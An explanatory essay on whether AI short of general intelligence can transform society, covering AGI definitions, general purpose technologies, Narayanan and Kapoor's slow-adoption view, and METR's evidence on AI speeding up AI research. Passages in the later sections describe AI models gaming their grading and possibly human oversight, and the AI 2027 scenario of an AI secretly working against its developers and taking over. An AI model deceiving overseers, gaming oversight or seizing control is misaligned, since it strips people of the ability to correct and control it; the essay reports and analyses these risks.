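# Can narrow deployed AI transform society before general intelligence arrives?

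## What "narrow", "general" and "transform" mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that could do nearly all the cognitive work people do. Much of the writing on the future of AI treats the arrival of AGI as the event that matters, and much research on AI risk prepares for it. Steam engines and electric motors had no intelligence, but they transformed societies by spreading over decades into factories, transport and homes. AI might do the same without ever becoming general. Some economists and computer scientists expect this to happen slowly, as firms and institutions adopt the tools. Others think the effects of AI before AGI will seem minor compared with what follows. Still others worry that harms from systems already in use could compound into a catastrophe without AGI.

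The debate mixes the factual question of whether AI short of general intelligence can transform society with a practical one, which is whether people who want to reduce the risks should focus on the arrival of AGI or on the combined effects of systems in use. Answering the factual question does not settle the practical one. Someone who believes that existing AI will remake medicine and office work over twenty years may still want most safety research to go into AGI, because there might be no second chance after a mistake there. It is also consistent to doubt that existing AI will transform anything and still want regulators to deal with the harm it does now.

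### Narrow systems and general models

For decades "narrow AI" meant a specialised system: one that engineers build for a single kind of task, such as playing chess, reading mammograms or ranking posts. The phrase "general intelligence" began as a protest against that kind of work. 虎嗅's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, retells the story. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth conference with the whole of human intelligence in mind. By about 2000 people were using the words for chess programs, spam filters and the voice guides in shopping centres. In 2001 some researchers who wanted the old ambition back were looking for a book title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". (The physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997. Hardly anyone had noticed.)

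Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't fit neatly into this division. Engineers train them on one task, predicting the next word of a text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that a model with both can attempt an open-ended range of requests, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Musser also separates breadth from level of ability, which people often confuse. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

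Most of the AI that people encounter in 2026 is a general-purpose model doing limited work. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week and that 300 million people a week ask it health questions, in an interview summarised by 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. Answering a health question is a narrow use, but the same model can write software or draft a contract. The instructions, permissions and connections around the model make the use narrow, and an owner can change them in an afternoon. The technical limits are loosening too. Brockman describes the past two years as a "connector era", when a model could work only with programs that somebody had written a special link for. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can operate ordinary software without such a link, much as a person does.

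The effects of specialised systems on medicine, driving or war are a clean test of narrow AI in the old sense, because a system built to read mammograms will never do bookkeeping. A chatbot that handles insurance claims is a less clean test. If millions of such deployments transform office work, someone who believes general intelligence is important can fairly attribute the change to the model's generality.

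### Whether AGI has already arrived

Asking what can happen before AGI requires a way to tell when AGI has arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reviews decades of proposed tests and finds none that the field generally accepts.

Some people have announced AGI anyway. At Astra's launch, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and a few days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports both remarks and the objections to them. AGI Society points out that neither man offered a definition or a threshold. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes Brockman conceding at the briefing that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" and calling it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term used to matter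 legally because AGI would trigger a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said that link is gone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term".

Among people who define AGI, whether they think it has arrived depends mostly on their definition. Agüera y Arcas thinks a system qualifies if it can handle an open-ended range of tasks, and argued in 2023, with the computer scientist Peter Norvig, that AGI was already here. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and asks why economic value should mark the threshold of intelligence. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs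 the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported a nearly perfect score for Astra but declined to call the model AGI.

Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, asks for more than any of these. He wants the full range of human cognition, including original thought, and proposes testing whether a system given only the science known before 1901 can derive what Einstein published in 1905. In July 2026 he still spoke of a "precious window before AGI arrives", as quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. He had long put AGI five to ten years away, but shortened that to three to five at the start of the year and two to three by October, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Joscha Bach, one of the first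 researchers to embrace the idea of AGI, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, whereas present models consume most of the internet. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic, was impressed by Astra but expected it to struggle with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Test results are uneven enough to support both sides of the debate over whether AI is now general. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle worlds without stating the rules or the goal. In September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the foundation's standard test software, and 99.9% with software that let the model keep its own reasoning from one step to the next; it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In December, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra,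 had reached 100%, again only with a special setup. OpenAI's September figures for Astra include 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. That same month the company released a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to OpenAI, as relayed by AGI Society, an unreleased and stronger model found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. Yet Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test that 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, considers closer to real office work. Reliability is also a weak point. According to 虎嗅, Astra could work alone for about twelve hours if the user accepted a 50% success rate, but for only about seventy minutes if the user needed 80%.

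If AGI means AI that does nearly all the cognitive work people do, no system in public use at the end of 2026, including Astra, qualifies. People who prefer Agüera y Arcas's looser definition will say that chatbots qualified years ago. For them, the question becomes whether systems with roughly the present abilities can transform society by spreading through it, but little else changes. It may also be impossible to say when AGI arrived. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend so smoothly into growth already under way that nobody will be able to find the turning point afterwards.

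### General purpose technologies

Economists use the word "general" in a sense unrelated to intelligence. A general purpose technology is one that is widely used, keeps improving and prompts many further innovations. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in 1995, and Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain the mechanism in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. An advance in the industry that makes the technology raises the payoff to research in the industries that use it. Those industries invent new products and new ways of organising work around the technology, which prompt further advances in the industry that makes it. This feedback lets such technologies sustain growth for decades, while most inventions run into diminishing returns. It also means that the gains depend on what users invent. For example, the benefits of electric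 motors to manufacturing went beyond lower energy bills only once factories had worked out what else to do with them.

In 2005, Richard Lipsey and colleagues emphasized how a technology develops over time, from having much room for improvement to being widely used, with many uses and many spillovers into other activities. Electricity, the steam engine and the computer meet this standard, but nuclear energy, though important, has too few uses.

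Agrawal and colleagues assume that AI is a general purpose technology, and describe its benefit as cheaper prediction, in the statistical sense of filling in missing information. They admit that AI could be a new general purpose technology, a late stage of the computing that has been spreading since the 1950s, one part of a broader shift to data science, or none of these. Their account does make clear that a technology can reshape an economy without any single machine being able to do most of what a person does, as electric motors did.

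### How much change counts as transformation

People began using the term "transformative AI" to discuss large effects without assuming human-like machines. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or more significant. Two years later Allan Dafoe, then a governance researcher at Oxford, wrote of "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Both definitions specify the AI's effects but not its abilities. Karnofsky's threshold is very high, and perhaps two episodes in human history have met it. Dafoe's is lower, or at least vaguer, and it includes changes in power, so AI that let one state dominate its rivals would qualify even if nobody grew richer.

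Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone thought that definitions like these left too much unexplained, including what makes a change "radical" and what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which they later revised, defines three levels of transformation and gives three tests for telling them apart.

To count as transformative at any level, a change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. A change can become irreversible because people depend on it. Cutting off electricity now would probably kill people on a vast scale, because hospitals and trade run on it. A change can also become irreversible by altering incentives, as nuclear weapons did, since no great power can plan for war as if nobody knew how to build them. But irreversibility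 alone would include trivial changes such as the QWERTY keyboard, which was patented in 1878 and is about as hard to replace as anything people use. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add breadth, meaning how many parts of life the change reaches, and extremity, meaning how large the change is for its time.

| Level | What has to change | Historical analogue | Suggested route for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
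| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education, practically irreversibly | Nuclear weapons | Wider use of existing surveillance tools and autonomous weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is one sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Language models as everyday interfaces; automated decision-making learned from recorded data |
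| Radically transformative | The same breadth, plus a break in long-run measures of human well-being or the reversal of trends that looked permanent | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or that automate much of science |

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below the industrial revolution, which can seem odd given how much of modern life depends on electricity. They base the ranking on long-run data. Plotted from 2000 BCE, world output and the capacity to make war both turn sharply upward around the industrial revolution, and no single technology since has changed those trends as much by itself.

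Separating the three levels turns "can AI short of AGI transform society?" into three questions, and a yes to one is no evidence for the next. The threshold for the narrow level is fairly low. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought it plausible that wider use of the AI of their day could reach it with no further technical progress. Their examples were surveillance that permanently strengthens states against their citizens, and drone swarms that alter warfare as nuclear weapons did. They define all three levels by potential, so this is a claim about what wide use might do. Showing that it has transformed any domain would require separate evidence. They also grant that the damage might not stay inside one domain, since surveillance good enough to make a dictatorship permanent would affect most of life.

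The comparison with electricity applies to the middle level. Its economic tests are whether AI spreads across most sectors and whether productivity rises with it. The definition doesn't require AGI. The industry then roughly followed one of the two proposed routes, continued scaling of language models.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that AI could reach the top level without fully human-level intelligence, for instance as a large collection of separate services that together perform most economically relevant tasks. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "systems", in the plural, that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A good enough collection of services would be AGI by that definition, though by Hassabis's standard it might not be close. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about such a world and still disagree about whether narrow AI had transformed it.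 Automating much of scientific research is a clearer case, because it could speed up progress enormously while leaving most other jobs to people.

The scheme leaves out some harms that matter in practice. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone exclude racial and gender bias in AI systems because, they argue, societies have made progress against such bias and can make more. A harm can therefore be serious, widespread and worth a great deal of effort without counting as transformation at any level.

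The levels also don't have to arrive in order. Steam power went on to produce the largest kind of transformation, while nuclear weapons changed war but did not directly lead to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open which pattern AI will follow. If the smaller changes come first, they give societies some warning and practice before the larger ones. If AI can jump to the top level without passing through the lower ones, preparing for that level is a separate task, and monitoring the systems already in use will not be enough.

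## The view that AI transforms society slowly, through adoption

The best-known case for slow transformation is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, whose enormous effects took decades to appear. Many readers took the word to mean "unimportant", and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

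The argument concerns the steps between a laboratory building a capable model and a hospital or law firm working differently because of it. Most of these steps depend on how quickly people and organisations change, so faster research shortens only the first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they found it strange that interest in their essay surged when GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025.

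They also offer the view as advice. They argue that people can and should keep AI as a tool under their control, and their prediction depends partly on people doing so.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt an older theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and the learning that follows. They use "diffusion" only for the changes in organisations, laws and norms that let a technology deliver its benefits. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave each stage its own measure of progress and limits on speed.

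| Stage | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a system can do and what it does reliably |
| Adoption | Surveys of use | Learning curves and safety |
| Diffusion | Economic indicators | Reorganising firms, changing laws and norms |

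In medicine, invention is slow partly because AI can't get some of the knowledge it would need. Somebody has to give a drug to patients to find out whether it works, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies probably won't let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly, and shouldn't. Much of what experienced staff know is unwritten, and privacy concerns can keep records out of training data.

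Their main medical example, which concerns innovation, is a specialised system that Epic Systems built to warn doctors of sepsis, a condition in which early treatment is vital. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56% of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's software. Epic put the system's accuracy at 76% to 83%. Researchers at the University of Michigan then compared its predictions with the records of 38,455 patients, 2,552 of whom had developed sepsis. According to the AI Incident Database, the system raised an alert for only 843 of the 2,552, and 88% of all its alerts were false alarms. A follow-up study, described in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), used only data from before patients received tests or treatment. The model then did no better than chance, which suggests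 that it had been picking up the suspicions of doctors who were already ordering tests.

The case shows how a product can look accurate to its developer and fail on the wards. But it fits poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that concern for safety slows adoption where mistakes are costly. That concern slows adoption only if somebody checks the product, and hospitals were using this tool before anyone outside Epic had tested it credibly. It came as part of their record software, which presumably made it easy to switch on.

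Products for work of this kind improve mainly through use, so slow adoption also slows innovation. Steve Newman, who reviewed the essay in *Lab vs. Life*, contrasts the chess program AlphaZero with Waymo's driverless cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human player after three hours of play against itself, while Waymo's cars took about twenty years to develop because engineers had to test each version on real roads. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan says that AI can learn to handle unusual cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher arguing the other side, asked what would happen if skills learned where data is plentiful carried over to areas where it is scarce. If they carry over well, this speed limit mostly disappears, but no historical comparison can settle whether they will.

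At the adoption stage, the number of people with access to a tool is a poor measure of how they use it. The American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but its figure includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. In the wider economy, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". These surveys are two years old, so they are better evidence for that distinction than for how much people use AI now.

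Diffusion, in the narrower sense Narayanan and Kapoor use, depends on institutions. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation discourage doctors from handing decisions to a chatbot, and would still do so if the chatbot improved. Narayanan and Kapoor also repeatedly find that AI helps with parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while the bottlenecks are hard to change. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

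### Why test scores say little about effects

GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is very weak evidence that it could practise law. The exam tests recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and mostly leaves out practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in other fields too, tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like professional work, so people who follow AI through benchmarks will keep overestimating its effects.

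A high average score can also hide unreliability. An employer needs to know whether a system will succeed nearly every time, and which failures to expect. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). GPT-6 Astra, for example, can work alone for far less time when users need a higher success rate.

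Radiology suggests that even testing AI fairly on every task in a job might not predict what happens to that job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades, though nobody seems to have identified an ability in which radiologists still surpass AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

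The argument has held up worst in software. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering hard to measure but apparently modest. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan described very rapid advances in software engineering and AI research, and told the audience that the problem of adapting had reached their own field first. Few of the limits that slow adoption in medicine apply to software, because a computer can check much of a programmer's work and a mistake usually harms nobody, so these advances weaken the argument less than they seem to. They do suggest that the timetable could differ greatly between fields.

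### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable, and the bomb immediately affected the war and world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect researchers to disagree about when AGI has been built. They also expect that a system that passed every agreed test would still have to go through product development, training and reorganisation before it changed the economy. If a company announces AGI, businesses and regulators therefore have no reason to change their plans.

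They have another objection to defining AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Whether AI can do that depends partly on what people let it do. For example, if society refuses to let AI run experiments on patients, AI can't replace medical researchers, however capable it is. Laboratory tests alone therefore couldn't show that a system met this definition, and nobody would know until AI had spread through the economy.

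The medical example is weaker than it seems. Human researchers also need permission for trials, and an AI that did all the thinking while people held the licences would still transform medical research. It might even quickly transform the work that doesn't involve patients.

In discussing AI's dangers, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability, or whether it can solve a given task, from its power, or how far it can change the world around it. They criticise Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, for mixing the two. His definition of "powerful AI" includes proving theorems, which is a capability, but also ordering materials and giving people directions, which a system can do only if its owner allows it. Kapoor and Narayanan expect companies to keep AI under supervision because uncontrolled systems make expensive mistakes, and they want regulation to strengthen that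 incentive.

Newman thinks the whole view depends on one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI so general and intelligent that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is that people won't be tempted to stop supervising AI. The history of technology is some evidence for the prediction but much weaker evidence for the choice, because no earlier machine could take over the supervision as well as the work. Kapoor and Narayanan also leave military AI out of their analysis, though the pressure to remove human supervision is arguably strongest there.

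They acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a person can consistently accept one and doubt the other. Someone could agree that AI will take decades to change hospitals and still think a single badly controlled system might do great harm long before then.

### Hanson and Garfinkel on general purpose technologies

The economist Robin Hanson gives the same timescale but focuses much less on AI itself. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT here means "general purpose technology"), he recalls working as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and believing the hype of the time. He counts four times since 1900 when stock prices and enthusiasm for automation boomed together. The first three booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon.

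During the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, enthusiasts dismissed economists who said the old rules still applied to the internet. Hanson thinks those economists were basically right. Steam, electricity and personal computers paid off only after firms had reorganised their processes and made complementary investments, and the internet also took much longer to pay off than its enthusiasts had promised. Andrew McAfee, who studies technology and business, accepts this history but expects generative AI to move faster, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that earning money from AI takes much more than that, and that many who have tried say it is hard.

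Hanson says that nobody needs the technical details to see the big picture. That is true only if AI is the same kind of technology as steam and electricity, and we need those details to tell whether it is.

Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that AI is starting to look like a general purpose technology, and that such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics gradually, with some areas changing well before others. But if AI eventually supplants human labour in most domains, Garfinkel expects a period of unusually profound change, whose closest precedents would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. AI that could replace people in most work could presumably also do some of the reorganising that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

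Even a revolution of that size could be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged below 3%, and that the period was remarkable for how long the growth lasted. So Garfinkel's second argument weakens the case for a slow transition without showing that the transition would be fast.

### How the view stood in late 2026

In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said AI would be as transformative as the industrial revolution, a larger comparison than the 2025 essay's opening one to electricity and the internet. He said the framework is correct and useful "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep" over it, and he denies that anything a company achieves in the laboratory could suddenly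 put everyone out of work.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that their thesis would hold even if AI learned to improve itself, because many of the limits lie outside the technology. They admitted only in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. A year later they moved this exception into the main statement. Their claim still applies to AI at roughly present levels, but the framework is now less reassuring about the scenario that worries its opponents most.

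In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a non-profit research group, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They describe advanced AI as a transformative general purpose technology, but expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. They regard existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against the risks, centred on resilience, which is a society's ability to absorb shocks and recover.

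The founders position STABL between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect institutions as they are. For example, some technologists say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the obstacle, but want to know whether computer simulation or different regulation could make trials faster. If trials are slow partly because of rules that governments can change, a government that took STABL's advice would shorten the decades-long timetable that the founders themselves forecast.

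### What would prove the view wrong

The word "normal" seems to exclude nothing if AI can spread quickly or slowly, and do much harm or little, and still qualify. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that AI hardly sounds normal if, as Narayanan foresees, chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, calling their thesis "almost tautological" and a very weak claim. They think it is worth stating because it contradicts the belief that superintelligence is coming.

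They have nevertheless named some observations that would count against them, and made predictions that could fail:

- **Recursive self-improvement.** If AI achieves it, they say, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. STABL plans regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that the agents had written.
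- **Rapid effects once AI is capable enough.** They want to track when agents reach the level of ability that transformative effects in a field would require. Reaching it would put their claims about other barriers under much greater stress, and those claims would fail if large effects followed at once.
- **Superhuman forecasting.** They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections.
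- **Superhuman persuasion.** They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.
- **Profitable AI without proper control.** They expect poorly controlled AI to make too many errors to be worth using, so that more and more human work consists of specifying tasks and supervising AI.

A new model, however impressive, would not count, and neither would a company's announcement of AGI or a large number of users.

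With this list, Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge that nothing could refute their view, but only the first two items bear directly on how fast AI changes society. An AI that forecast elections very well would undermine their doubts about superintelligence, yet hospitals might still take thirty years to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their predictions and hardly any dates, though when asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025.

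Hanson suggests measuring whether AI noticeably affects economic growth or the share of people in work, which is easier to check. A large effect on either within the next few years would refute the prediction that the transformation will take decades. Seeing no such effect would be weaker evidence for that prediction, because people who expect AI to transform the economy suddenly, once it becomes general, also expect little effect on those figures beforehand.

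## The view that the arrival of general intelligence is what matters

Many of the people with the greatest hopes or fears for AI don't expect present systems to change society much. They think the great change will come with AGI, and too fast for institutions to correct their mistakes. They argue that an AGI could do the work of adopting AI, which would avoid the delays that slowed the adoption of electricity. It could also do AI research, and so improve faster than institutions adapt. They add that people who lost control of it might never get it back.

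### Who does the work of adopting AI

When a hospital adopts new software, people have to connect it to old records, rewrite procedures, train staff and satisfy regulators. Most of this is cognitive work, so an AI that could do all cognitive work could do most of it, in thousands of hospitals at once. With the electric motor, people had to redesign the factories. If earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to do this kind of work, their history is weak evidence about how quickly an AI that can do the work itself would spread.

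*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. It objects to the comparison with electricity, arguing that earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts, while AI does some of the thinking. On this account, slow adoption is evidence about institutions but hardly any evidence about AI itself.

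The post also uses chess to question whether people will remain useful as supervisors. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of one human and one computer, and argued that they beat the strongest computers playing alone. By about 2013 the human added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed, and that in many other fields chance limits how well anyone can perform, and people are already close to that limit. The post counters that accuracy in predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% until AlphaFold, DeepMind's specialised system, reached about 90%.

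But some delays, such as the wait for results from a clinical trial, are not caused by a shortage of clever labour, and voters or courts can reject a change however well AI has planned it. Rivalry between states might weaken some of these limits. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes governments setting up special economic zones where AI-run industry is exempt from the usual rules. That is a political forecast, and Kokotajlo's record on those is worse than his record on technology. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo made remarkably accurate predictions about AI up to 2026 but was wrong overall about social effects, which Kokotajlo conceded.

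The threshold argument can still hold if hospitals adopt AI slowly, because it requires fast adoption in only one industry. An AI company can use a new model in its own research almost as soon as training ends. The staff already know how to use it, and a failed experiment harms no patients. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, but a company that uses unreleased models to build the next ones is deploying AI as part of developing it.

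### The feedback loop

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company whose AI speeds up its research on algorithms by 50% in early 2026. By March 2027 the AI outperforms the best human programmers, but research goes only about four times faster than it would without AI, because programming was just one of the things holding it back. By September the AI surpasses the best human researchers, and research goes about fifty times faster, making a year's progress every week. Superintelligence follows within months. The staff find signs that the AI has been working against them. In one ending they continue out of fear of China, and the AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down and rebuild the AI with closer oversight, and people stay in charge.

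The scenario depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour adds to total research effort, which also requires computing power for experiments. More effort produces better AI. If each improvement takes less time than the last, progress accelerates even on a fixed stock of chips. One weak link can prevent this. For example, a million extra AI researchers might achieve little if they had to wait for the same chips.

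An AI that excelled at AI research could start the loop even if it were mediocre at everything else, such as bookkeeping or nursing. The important threshold might therefore come before AGI as most people define it.

### Why a loss of control might be final

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord treats it as a decisive moment after which people can no longer change course. (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, another philosopher, argues that many smaller harms could compound to the same end.) Societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, as they did with boilers and aircraft. That method fails if the first serious accident is an existential catastrophe, so even a fairly small chance of one would justify a lot of preparation.

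Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported. The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. A model that had learned this might try to game human oversight too.

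This danger doesn't depend on AGI either. To take control from people, an AI would need skills such as hacking and deception, along with access to important systems, but not the ability to do nearly every job. Christiano's three years therefore depend on how quickly those skills improve, which depends partly on the strength of the feedback loop.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI research and development was speeding up at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal test scores, computing use, staffing and interviews with about fifteen employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on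 well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The factor of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of this redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

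Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz puts the finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline and says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until full recursive self-improvement. But METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, though it finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

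Davidson concludes from METR's finding that AI is closer to automating AI research, and approaching it faster, than Davidson had thought. The finding only moderately changed Davidson's view on whether progress would then keep accelerating. Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views of bottlenecks. A shortage could still start to limit further gains at a threefold or tenfold increase in pace.

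METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than a trend line. However, the pilot covers only one task, and its results can be measured by timing the script.

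### What time horizons measure

METR is best known for a chart of "time horizons". It pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the common misreading that a twelve-hour horizon means a model can work unattended for twelve hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

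The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would reach a working month (about 170 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in the autumn of 2028. People who extrapolate this trend understandably believe that a threshold is near.

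The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about human completion times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. Recent progress has been at horizons above 30 minutes, so this criticism doesn't explain it.

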